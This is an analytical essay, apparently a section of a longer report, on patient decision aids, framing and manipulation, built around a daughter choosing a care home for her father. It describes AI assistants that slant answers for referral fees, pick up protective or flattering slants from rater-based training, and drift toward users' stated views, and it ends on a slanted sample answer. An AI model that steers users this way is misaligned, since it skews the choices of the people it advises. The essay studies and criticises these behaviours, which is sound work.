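Researchers usually check a decision aid's balance by asking users whether it seemed slanted. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies that did this with at least ten people. The share of users who considered the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. That share was at least 71% in the six studies of aids that set out options side by side, and at most 57% in the other four.

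The difference is large, but the studies compared different aids on different diseases, so something else about the better-rated aids could explain it. Users also can't notice an option that nobody told them about. People who talked to the approving chatbots described earlier often called them objective, which is another reason not to rely on users' impressions. *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Brogård Andersen and colleagues, 2021) found 42 articles that measured balance but only 8 that evaluated mechanisms that might introduce bias. It recommends testing new features for cognitive bias in experiments and asking both patients and experts for their opinions.

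Even approved decision aids can omit options or consequences. In *Patient decision aids*, Gheondea-Eladi (2019) drew a decision tree for each of 20 approved aids, showing the choices and what could follow from them. Twelve of the aids left some branches undiscussed. Many offered two options when more existed, and some grouped several courses of action under "do not take" the treatment. A daughter who sees only "care home" and "no care home" would have the same problem, because the second option could mean anything from a daily carer to no help at all.

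Checklist reviews can give a more favorable impression. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, 96% of 51 aids met the criterion on balance, though only 47% met all seven essential criteria. Gheondea-Eladi examined different aids, so the results don't conflict. But an aid can describe the good and bad features of two options fairly and still omit a third. In *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke*, only three of nine aids met all the qualifying criteria in the previous version of the standards. One that failed was a manual that deliberately put positive information first.

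### What the trials found

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the most recent review of decision aids by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical trials. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of guidelines or nothing.

| Result | With a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
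|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Choice that fits informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
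| Regret | No difference | 22 | High |

If, hypothetically, 30 in 100 patients under usual care made a choice that fitted their informed values, a ratio of 1.75 would raise this to between 52 and 53. Regret averaged 1.2 points lower with the aids, with a confidence interval from 3.1 points lower to 0.6 higher, so aids evidently neither cause nor prevent much regret. Using an aid during a consultation lengthened it by about a minute and a half.

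These results are strong evidence that the aids inform people, but weaker evidence that they don't steer them. Suppose an aid for the daughter emphasized safety. She might then say that safety mattered most to her and choose the care home. Her choice would fit her stated values, but the aid would have influenced both. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people about their values before they read the aid, or randomly assign them to aids with different emphases. Low regret is also weak evidence, since people can be content with a choice they were steered toward.

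The trials also mostly tested each aid as a whole, so they don't show which parts produced the benefit. *The Meaning of Screening* attributes the better fit between choices and values to aids that include exercises for clarifying values. But the Cochrane review's definition of an aid already requires some help with values, so a fair test would compare stronger and weaker versions of that help. Of the features discussed here, researchers have separately tested frames, the format of the numbers, the order of options and the amount of detail, mostly on imaginary cases. The evidence for side-by-side displays comes from comparing whole aids.

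Aids also seem to add less when ordinary care is already good. An aid for women considering breast reconstruction did no better than standard care at reducing decisional conflict, a measure of how unsure, uninformed and unclear about their values people feel (*Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*). In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients' conflict scores fell to about 10 out of 100 after counseling, with or without the aid. Caregivers who used the aid had lower scores after statistical adjustment, but they numbered only 13, and the unadjusted difference could be due to chance.

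NZ Doctor points out that none of the trials in the Cochrane review measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. The trials show that patients understood more and felt better prepared, but not whether they later got the kind of life they had hoped for.

### Should an aid ever steer?

According to the standards body's definition, quoted in *Empowering patients in decision‐making in radiation oncology*, decision aids "do not advise people to choose one option over another". The ethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues challenged this principle in *Decision aids* (2013). Patients already have fears and false beliefs, and their doctors have habits. A neutral aid might leave these biases in place, while one that leaned against them could bring the patient to a more balanced view.

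In Baylor College of Medicine's *'Nudge' can be ethical choice*, Blumenthal-Barby says that it can be "okay for a decision aid to favor one option more". One example is early prostate cancer. Many patients could safely choose active surveillance (regular checks instead of immediate treatment), but doctors often don't offer it. Medical News Today gives colorectal cancer screening as another example. An aid could steer patients by putting an option first, correcting common misconceptions or reporting what similar patients chose.

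Abhyankar and colleagues, who include Blumenthal-Barby, also give arguments against steering. A balanced aid may weaken a bias on its own by getting patients to consider information they would otherwise skip, although nobody has established that this is enough. A separate section can correct misconceptions without biasing the comparison. If the evidence strongly favors one option, a developer can openly try to persuade patients but should call the result a "health promotion tool" so that they know its purpose.

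The prostate example doesn't require much steering, because if doctors fail to mention surveillance, an aid can list it and describe it as fully as surgery. The disagreement is more serious when patients know about an option and undervalue it. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have an exaggerated fear of surveillance and 40 have weighed it fairly (invented figures). An aid that promotes surveillance might correct the view of the 60 but would bias the other 40. A developer can at least survey patients to find out how common the fear is, but an assistant has to guess from a few sentences whether the daughter is too afraid of care homes or not afraid enough.

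Blumenthal-Barby has also argued that some nudging is unavoidable, the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck reports. This is true of wording and tone, because a doctor has to use some words. But a doctor can often choose the less slanted of two descriptions, so it doesn't follow that deliberate steering is equally acceptable. In a later book, Blumenthal-Barby defends nudging with qualifications and argues that whether a nudge is justified depends partly on how much better off it makes the patient, according to Blackwell's summary. This standard is hard to apply to the father, because people disagree about whether a safer life with less freedom would be better for him.

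In *Ethical considerations if doctors persuade patients*, Nancy Schoenborn and colleagues asked 20 older women near Baltimore whether doctors should persuade patients to leave their homes after several falls. Some approved because of the benefit to health, while others wanted the patient to decide regardless of the benefit. The women found stories about other patients more acceptable than attempts to make someone feel guilty. Stories may be gentler, but a doctor who tells only those about patients who did well in care homes still gives a slanted account.

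### Chatbots as decision aids

Patients already use general assistants much like decision aids. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), people kept diaries of how they used LLMs while seeking health care. One wrote that the model had carefully explained the pros and cons of three surgical options. Another followed two models' advice to get an ear examination immediately.

People can get a good explanation and still make a poor decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study, found that people who used LLMs identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The study was about recognizing an illness rather than weighing values, but assistants that help with either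 probably need to be tested with real users.

Some trials now test whether chatbots reduce decisional conflict. *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* randomly assigned patients to use ChatGPT-4o before their visit, after it or not at all. Lower conflict is a reasonable goal for anxious patients, but a chatbot could also achieve it by confidently telling them what to do, so other measures matter too. In a pilot trial of a chatbot for genetic testing, the average conflict score was 33 out of 100 with the chatbot and 53 without it, but knowledge rose by only 0.57 points out of 10 with the chatbot and 0.36 without (*Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*). The pilot was too small to establish an effect on either measure, but people may have become much more comfortable with their decision while learning little more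 about it.

LLMs can also write decision aids. *Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management* reviewed aids for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. AI systems had written some of the aids from a single simple prompt, and nobody had yet tested those with patients. Most evaluations of clinical LLMs use simulated settings, and evidence from live care is scarce (Basu, 2026).

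An assistant that recommends a treatment also has to decide how much weight to give each of the patient's values, a problem that a conventional aid avoids. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) proposes labels that disclose a clinical system's default values, for example whether it gives priority to sharing resources or to the individual patient's preferences. The daughter could learn from a label that a system usually puts safety first, but she would still have to work out how that had affected its answer about her father.

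About 19% of people who make decisions for a patient in intensive care have moderate to severe long-term regret, according to *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients*, so better help could matter a great deal to them. *Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool* describes a trial that combines a digital tool for families with scheduled meetings with doctors, for 370 patients in seven American hospitals. The trial mainly measures whether care centers on the patient, which is better suited to detecting a bad influence than the relative's peace of mind. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, doctors revised AI drafts about end-of-life care before anyone rated them. Ratings of such texts don't show how they would affect a family's decision, and users of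 an ordinary assistant get answers that no doctor has revised.

### From treatments to moral questions

Some features of decision aids would work in almost any answer about what to do. An assistant can state what happens if nothing changes, give probabilities in both frames, and compare options over the same period. It can also separate facts, such as how often people like the father fall, from the question of how much his safety should count against his wishes.

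The process behind a decision aid is harder to copy. Its developers know in advance which decision it covers, so they can look up the evidence, ask patients which outcomes matter, and test and correct a draft before anyone relies on it. An assistant writes a new answer for each question, and its answer may change if the daughter asks whether to keep her father at home instead of whether to move him. One good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good, so a reviewer would have to test the assistant across many questions and wordings.

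The facts are also less settled. A lung cancer aid can draw on survival rates from thousands of patients, but there may be no reliable figure for how often families become closer after a parent moves into a care home. If an assistant puts only measurable results in a table, it will give numbers for falls and costs but only a vague sentence about dignity. Users might then pay more attention to the numbers even though the table looks balanced, but inventing a number for dignity would be worse.

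Treating the options equally makes sense when reasonable, informed patients would choose differently, but moral questions don't always have two reasonable answers. If the nurse who discovered the billing fraud asks an assistant whether to destroy the records, giving equal space to both options would make destroying them seem more defensible than it is. Someone has to decide which questions deserve balance, and people who disagree about morality may also disagree about that.

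The largest difference is whose values count. A patient choosing between surgery and radiation will live with the result, so an aid succeeds if the choice fits what that patient cares about. Some trials in the Cochrane review involved decisions for a family member, where the person using the aid may not bear the consequences (Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*). An exercise that asked the daughter only what mattered to her might show that she valued her free time most, and the care home would fit that value well. She would still need to ask what her father wants, and how much his wishes should count now that he has dementia.

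## When a frame is manipulative

An assistant answering the daughter has to choose its words and mention some option first, and both choices can influence her. If influence alone made an answer manipulative, no assistant could give her an honest one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises this problem for proposals that would class all intentional influence as manipulation. Developers write software that orders math exercises so as to change what students believe, and the software would be useless if it didn't. True statements can also be manipulative. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can do it by mentioning several real, recent crashes.

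### Does the lack of a neutral frame excuse every frame?

A doctor has to quote either a survival rate or a death rate, or choose which to give first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Some defenders of nudging conclude that choosing a frame on purpose isn't manipulative, since people would have encountered some frame anyway.

The philosopher Robert Noggle replies with a story in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). Jones is going to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump. The story is a little unfair to doctors, who usually mean well, but it shows what the argument misses. The daughter will inevitably read some frame, but whoever designs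 the assistant has a lot of control over which one.

Some frames are less slanted than others. Standards for decision aids recommend giving both the positive and the negative figure, such as the survival rate and the death rate, so the assistant only has to choose their order. An assistant also has to list one option first, but it can vary which one comes first from user to user.

The argument also assumes that the available frames give people the same information. Yeo disputes this for survival and death rates in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, citing evidence that people may infer different limits from the two numbers, as in the "at least 200" reading of the disease problem. If they do, a doctor who quotes only the survival rate to encourage an operation may mislead the patient about the odds.

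A second nudge can weaken even an unavoidable one. *Nudging, bullshitting, and the meta-nudge* suggests that doctors use such a "meta-nudge" to counter undesirable influences on a patient's consent. An assistant might, for example, ask the daughter to restate the fall rate the other way round before she decides.

### Three answers about the care home

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Three invented answers to the daughter help to show where their accounts differ:

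- **The paid slant.** Care homes pay the assistant's developer for referrals, so the developer instructs the assistant to favor them. The answer says that three in ten people like her father have a serious fall, describes a broken hip in detail and gives his wish to stay half a sentence. It doesn't mention paid carers or the referral fees.
- **The trained slant.** The daughter gets the same answer, word for word, but nobody asked for it and there are no fees. During fine-tuning, raters preferred answers that sounded protective, and the assistant learned to write them.
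- **The open recommendation.** The assistant writes "I would start visiting care homes", gives its reasons, states the best reason against and describes the other options fairly.

### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015), a legal scholar who helped popularize nudges, regards an attempt to influence a choice as manipulative insofar as it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the person's ability to think the choice through. He leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a warning about deer on the road clearly isn't, and a vivid pitch for a mortgage is a borderline case. A common sign of manipulation is that people later feel betrayed, with good reason. The daughter would probably feel this way if she found out about the referral fees.

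One difficulty is that many harmless influences, such as dressing well for a job interview, involve little reflection. Another, which Klenk (2021) points out in *(Online) manipulation*, is that what counts as "sufficiently" depends on a prior view of how people ought to influence one another.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it, often because it exploits a weakness in how people make decisions. Framing effects fit this definition well because people rarely notice them.

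But some manipulation seems to happen in the open. Klenk borrows the example of Janice, who cancels a trip to New York because her father keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". In another example, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, is about to turn 30 and starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her plan not to have children. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. That may be true of Janice, but it is less convincing for Zaire, because the advertisements give her no reason.

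Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. Whether the care homes' developer manipulated the daughter would then depend on how alert she was. Governments might also find it easier to teach users to spot slanted answers than to make companies stop producing them.

Noggle's own theory, the Mistake Account, is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, too much attention to a minor point, or giving in against one's better judgment. His earlier paper *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* applies a similar idea to emphasis. Drawing attention to a true fact is manipulative if it makes the fact stand out more than its importance to the decision warrants.

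This account is probably the most useful one for emphasis frames, but it requires knowing how important each fact is. On almost any moral view, half a sentence is too little for the wishes of the man who would have to move. It is much harder to say whether a fair answer would give his safety 40% or 60% of the space, because the daughter is partly asking how much safety should count.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. The definition doesn't imply that manipulation is always wrong. Parents often influence small children this way, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible.

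The definition mentions only reasons in favor of what the influencer wants, so it doesn't cover leaving out reasons against it. Suppose a doctor sincerely believes that the father should move, quotes the fall rate because it is a good reason, and leaves out every reason for him to stay. The doctor isn't careless in the sense the definition requires, but the daughter would get a lopsided view of the decision. Noggle's account handles this case better.

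| Account | Paid slant | Trained slant | Open recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Manipulative | Depends on whether someone must be trying to influence her | Not manipulative |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Manipulative | Not manipulative, because nobody meant to hide anything | Not manipulative |
| Induced mistake (Noggle) | Manipulative | Induces the same mistake, but perhaps without a manipulator | Not manipulative unless the reasons mislead her |
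| Careless influence (Klenk) | Manipulative | Manipulative if a system can be careless | Usually not manipulative |

The open recommendation does well on all four accounts, even though the footbridge experiments suggest that people may follow such advice without using the reasons. Sunstein's definition requires an answer to engage or appeal to reflection, and this one at least appeals to it. Klenk's account is stricter, since even a fair-looking answer might count as careless if the assistant includes reasons only because raters like answers that have them. The daughter couldn't tell whether this was so by reading the answer.

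### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

The paid slant and the trained slant would have the same effect on the daughter, so any difference between them has to come from whoever or whatever produced the answer. Sunstein's abstract applies his definition to "a statement or action", which could include the trained slant. The body of his paper applies it to "an effort to influence people's choices", which suggests that somebody has to be trying. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require the influence to be intentional. So does Noggle's earlier theory, according to Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024).

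People can apparently manipulate others without consciously intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She is trying to make them feel guilty but doesn't realize it. But Joan has a mind in which a motive could go unnoticed, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system has one. Her case therefore doesn't show that manipulation is possible without a mind.

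Klenk avoids the question of minds by looking at the function a design serves. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that a website's design can serve a function even if nobody intended the result. Similarly, if fine-tuning favored protective answers because raters approved of them, winning approval explains why the assistant writes them, whether or not they show the daughter any good reasons. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2025) argues that accounts based on intention miss this kind of unintended manipulation.

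However, this might apply to nearly everything an assistant writes after training on ratings, including its good answers. Raters sometimes reward an answer because its reasons are good, so manipulation would have to be a matter of degree.

Manipulation can also be defined by what an answer does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls an AI output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behavior by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information. The output must also be likely to undermine the quality or independence of the person's decision-making. This definition doesn't require intent, so the trained slant could qualify.

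The best definition depends on its purpose. Whether the slant was deliberate should matter to someone deciding how much to blame the developer, but much less to someone deciding whether to fix the answer. An accidental slant also becomes more like a deliberate one once the developer has run paired tests and found that its assistant leans toward care homes, because releasing it unchanged is then a choice. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate through recklessness about how they get their way. A developer who wants users to follow the assistant's advice and ignores the test results could fit that description.

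### Would the influence survive being made public?

In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Sunstein borrow a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, a government shouldn't adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. It would also rule out the paid slant, because no company would want to announce that it describes broken hips in detail to earn referral fees.

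But a company might be proud of its slant. It could advertise that "Our assistant puts your family's safety first," and the answer would still neglect the father's wishes. The principle also does little to address a slant from training that nobody has discovered.

A stricter version of the test is whether the influence would still work if people knew about it. Some critics of nudging expected defaults to fail this test. Rea explains in Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research that they thought people who knew about a default would resist it or even deliberately reject it.

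Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017), in *Warning*, tested whether defaults still influence people who have been told about them. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive that already had either comfort care or life extension ticked. Some learned about the defaults beforehand, while others learned afterward and could then revise their answers. Participants were told that another group had the opposite boxes ticked, so the default conveyed no information about which choice was better, as Hagmann (2014) notes in a talk on the experiment. The defaults still influenced people's decisions.

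This suggests that a default can influence people's choices even when they know about it and don't take it as advice. But the decisions were hypothetical, so participants had less reason to resist the default than they would on a real form. Disclosure can also weaken an effect without eliminating it.

People may react differently when a default conflicts with what they already want. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) reports that people who learned of such a default were more interested in finding out how to record their own care preferences than people with no default were (p = 0.043). Chew attributes this to reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. The evidence is preliminary, and the statistics contain an apparent error, since the estimated effect through reactance (2.48) lies far outside its own confidence interval (0.03 to 0.18). Still,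 disclosure would plausibly help most when people know what they want, and the daughter is asking for advice because she doesn't know.

An influence that still works after it is disclosed passes the stricter publicity test, but in that case disclosure doesn't protect people from it. Defenders of defaults can reasonably take the result as evidence that defaults don't depend on trickery. But the philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds manipulative advertising that deceives nobody "more appalling than reassuring".

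Disclosure is still worthwhile for other reasons. If the developer has to reveal the referral fees, the daughter can use a different assistant and journalists can criticize the company. But with only a general warning that an answer may be biased, she can't know how far to correct for it. Warnings didn't reliably help people who used biased writing assistants, and people are poor judges of whether advice has influenced them. A specific statement, such as "This answer left out paid carers," would probably be more useful to her.

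### Would she endorse it on reflection?

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes a test for manipulation that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning only that she has seen all the available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think about it. She doesn't have to reason well. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers can approximate them with real people.

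He defines deception in the same way, but for beliefs. Suppose the daughter thinks her father has a 20% chance of a serious fall, and would put it at 30% if she had seen all the evidence. An answer that raises her estimate to 25% brings her closer to 30%. One that raises it to 50% is deceptive, even though it moves her in the right direction, because it leaves her 20 percentage points away instead of 10.

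To test for manipulation, researchers would compare what people choose without the assistant, what they choose after reading its answer, and what they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. In an invented example, 40 of 100 people in the daughter's position choose the care home without help, and 60 do so after reading the slanted answer. After a week with all the evidence, 45 endorse it. At least 15 of the people who read the answer made a choice they wouldn't endorse under those conditions. The result would be the same whether the slant was paid for or came from training. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

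The test depends only on what people end up choosing, not on how they were led to choose it. If the paid slant happened to lead most users to the choice they would have endorsed anyway, it wouldn't be manipulative, even though the developer would have used the same slant if it had led them to a choice they wouldn't have endorsed. Tarsney accepts this and argues that outcomes are what matter.

A bigger problem for moral questions is that reflection may also depend on framing. The daughter would have to read all the evidence in some order and wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were still susceptible to framing when told to consider arguments on both sides, so two people could read the same evidence in different orders and endorse different choices. Researchers could vary the order and rely only on conclusions that stayed the same, but then the test might give no answer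 on the hardest questions.

The test also considers only the user's own judgment, although moral choices often affect other people. Suppose that after a week with all the evidence, the nurse who discovered the billing fraud would endorse keeping quiet to protect her friends. An assistant that persuaded her to report it would count as manipulative, even if it used only true statements and good arguments. Tarsney chose this standard to prevent AI systems from imposing their developers' values on users. The standard is easier to accept when a patient is choosing her own treatment than when a hospital is defrauding other people.

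### Steering people for their own good

Manipulation can help the person it targets. Sunstein gives the example of a smoker who desperately wants to quit. He argues that if welfare is what matters, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb, which usually works because people tend to know their own interests and manipulators often serve themselves. It can fail when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person.

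The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. It is hard to condemn Irving, though it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well under a nudge because many of the mental shortcuts involved are good rules. But he warns that a designer can exploit this reasoning to lead people where the designer wants.

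The smoker and Tonya have each already chosen a goal, but the daughter is asking what hers should be. To steer her toward the right answer, a developer would have to decide how much danger a man with early dementia may accept to stay in his house, and reasonable people disagree about that.

Tarsney makes a similar objection to paternalism by AI systems, which would mean training them to promote the values of their developers or regulators. He adds that paternalism is generally unnecessary when a judgment about what is good isn't controversial. The smoker is a counterexample, since he may need help even though everyone agrees that he should quit. But the claim is more plausible for moral advice. Nearly everyone would agree that the nurse shouldn't destroy the hospital's billing records, so an assistant can tell her not to and explain why.

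Steering is easiest to justify when a user has already reached a moral judgment and is struggling to act on it. If the nurse decides to report the fraud and asks the assistant to help her go through with it, the assistant could remind her of her reasons on the morning of the meeting. The reminder might well affect what she does, but she chose the goal and asked for help reaching it.

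## Rules for presenting moral options and how to test them

Developers can't read each answer before a user does, so they write rules and train their assistants to follow them. The published rules deal fairly well with an assistant that someone has told to push users in one direction, but less well with slants that nobody intended, such as a habit the assistant learned from its raters.

### What existing rules cover

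OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant never to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Steering included hiding relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which comes close to describing a one-sided emphasis frame. But an assistant that favors care homes because raters liked protective answers doesn't obviously have an agenda, so it is unclear whether the rule applied to it.

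Two other rules in that version didn't depend on motive. The factual parts of an answer to an objective question shouldn't change with how the question is phrased, and the assistant should apply the same standards to similar situations. OpenAI illustrated the second rule with a user who submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem for grading twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria. This is a small paired test in which the scores have to match. A model that gives Maria a lower score fails, even if nobody meant to favor Mike.

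However, the phrasing rule covered only facts. On subjective questions, the assistant had to explain its assumptions and reasons. An assistant that told the nurse to report the billing fraud in one conversation and to keep quiet in another would arguably have broken the consistency rule but not the phrasing rule.

OpenAI has since reorganized the Spec around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on October 29, 2026. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, such as the regret that could follow an angry email, according to passages of the Spec quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). But it may not treat its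 prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An assistant could therefore help the daughter reach a judgment she would endorse on reflection, but it couldn't act on its own guess about what she would decide.

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in practice to the old one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they don't show what the model should do when its values conflict. The care-home question involves such a conflict, because giving the daughter more control over the decision may leave her father with less.

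Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also change some of the defaults. In one example from the 2025 version, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, and the rules for ChatGPT itself were stricter. OpenAI has promised not to "intentionally" compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through its own hidden instructions, but this does not cover accidental slants. Since Mowshowitz found the order of authority basically unchanged in 2026, a care-home referral service could probably still build a somewhat slanted assistant on these models.

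By contrast, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules in its constitution, the document that describes the values and behavior it wants from its assistant, Claude. It accepts that this makes behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. A reviewer can check in seconds whether an answer gives both the 30 people who fall and the 70 who don't, but needs much longer to check whether the assistant used good judgment in giving only one of those numbers. Judgment is still useful when the nurse asks about destroying records, because a strict rule of balance would give the wrong answer.

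According to a commentary in Lawfare, Anthropic's constitution has Claude present balanced perspectives rather than advocate. The commentary quotes Anthropic's admission that its framework is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions", and points out that many traditions put family or community above individual autonomy. Anthropic also warns that Claude's answers might not always match the constitution.

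Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover lawful persuasion. An assistant that slanted its answers about moving a user's father in return for referral fees might break this law if the move seriously harmed him. An accidental slant is less clearly "purposefully manipulative", and most framing probably wouldn't meet the harm threshold.

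The clearest guidance on unintended framing is for users. In June 2026, Helming and Marsh published *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for politicians and officials, on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of algorithms. It compares two possible chatbot answers to a question about traffic congestion. One recommends charging drivers because this is efficient, and the other recommends more public transit because it serves all income levels. Both are defensible, so an official who only checks facts would approve whichever one the chatbot gave. The two advise officials to treat every output as a first draft "that reflects choices you didn't make" and to keep a short record of which choices they accepted.

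Helming and Marsh also recommend a "swap test", asking again with a different stated concern or audience to see whether the recommendation changes. In one of the small tests in AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, the prompt named a prominent German politician as the audience. Switching between a center-left and a center-right politician changed which policy the chatbot said the evidence "most strongly supports", even though the prompts included repeated requests for an evidence-based answer. Similar swaps didn't always have this effect, and the tests weren't designed to measure how often it happens.

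An official may have a manager who can check the record, but the daughter asking late at night has nobody to check it, so she depends more on the assistant's own rules.

### Seven rules and what they cost

The table lists seven candidate rules, each based on a finding about people or models. No experiment described here tested all seven together.

| Rule | Finding behind it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
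| Give both equivalent frames when a number matters | Support for a sure program fell 50 points when its description mentioned deaths | More figures to read, and more attention to whatever has figures |
| List the feasible options, including no change and a compromise | People chose an added option in about 60% of dilemmas | Weak options can look respectable |
| Say what the answer leaves out | 12 of 20 approved decision aids left parts of the decision undiscussed | Disclaimers that users learn to skip |
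| Vary the order of options or explain it | Reversing pairs changed models' moral rankings in 26 of 30 comparisons | Users with the same question get different answers |
| Name the values behind a recommendation | Chatbots with different moral principles moved users apart for at least two weeks | The named value may itself persuade |
| Ask how the other people involved see it | Participants apologized less often after a chatbot approved of their conduct | Can sound like an accusation, and is risky advice if the other person is abusive |
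| Ask which way the user leans before advising | People often misjudge whether advice has influenced them | Can commit the user to a first view and invite sycophancy |

Every rule makes the answer longer, while developers are under pressure to make answers shorter. On the day OpenAI published its revised Spec, it changed GPT-6 to give many ChatGPT users less flattering and more concise replies, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). One solution is to put the main points first and offer more on request, as OpenAI recommended in 2025 for explaining the side effects of advice. But many users will read only the first part, so that part has to be balanced too. If it only recommends visiting care homes and leaves the other options for a follow-up question, the care home becomes the default.

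The rule on options is harder to follow than it looks. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives an example of a good answer to someone deciding whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The answer describes the benefits and drawbacks of both but considers no other options, so it wouldn't help a user who works long hours and shouldn't get a dog yet.

An assistant also needs some way to avoid false balance. OpenAI told its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. This works reasonably well for factual questions, but wide acceptance of a moral view is weak evidence that it is right. In a town where nearly everyone expects daughters to look after their parents, an answer that followed this rule would put even more pressure on a daughter who asked for advice.

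"I haven't covered cost" is more useful than "there may be other factors" because it gives the user something specific to look up. However, an assistant can disclose only the omissions it knows about, and no rule can make it mention an option it never thought of.

Varying the order has a similar limit. If half of users see the care home first and half see it last, any effect of order should roughly cancel out across users, but each user could still be affected by the order they see. Sorting the options by something users can check, such as how much each would change for the father, at least gives them a reason for the order, but it puts the same option first every time.

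The most debatable rule is to ask which way the user is leaning. If the daughter writes down her view beforehand, she can later see whether the answer changed it. In a fictional example by Helming and Marsh, an official called Alex lists the groups affected by a traffic policy and their competing interests before opening a chatbot. Alex's manager can then compare the list with the final brief, but still suspects that the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described a looser version in an interview with *Die Zeit*, AlgorithmWatch reports. He gives a chatbot his unstructured thoughts, asks it to organize them and add two or three ideas, and repeats this four or five times.

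Models tend to move toward opinions that users state, and people may feel obliged to defend a view once they have typed it. An app could reduce the first problem by letting the daughter record her leaning in a private note that the assistant can't see. The assistant couldn't then address her particular worry, but she could share it after reading the answer.

### The care-home answer, rewritten

An ordinary answer to the daughter might read as follows (the fall rate is still invented):

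> "You've done more than anyone could ask. Three in ten people in your father's condition have a serious fall at home within a year, and many families at this stage join a care home's waiting list. I would start visiting care homes now. Shall I draft an email to one near you?"

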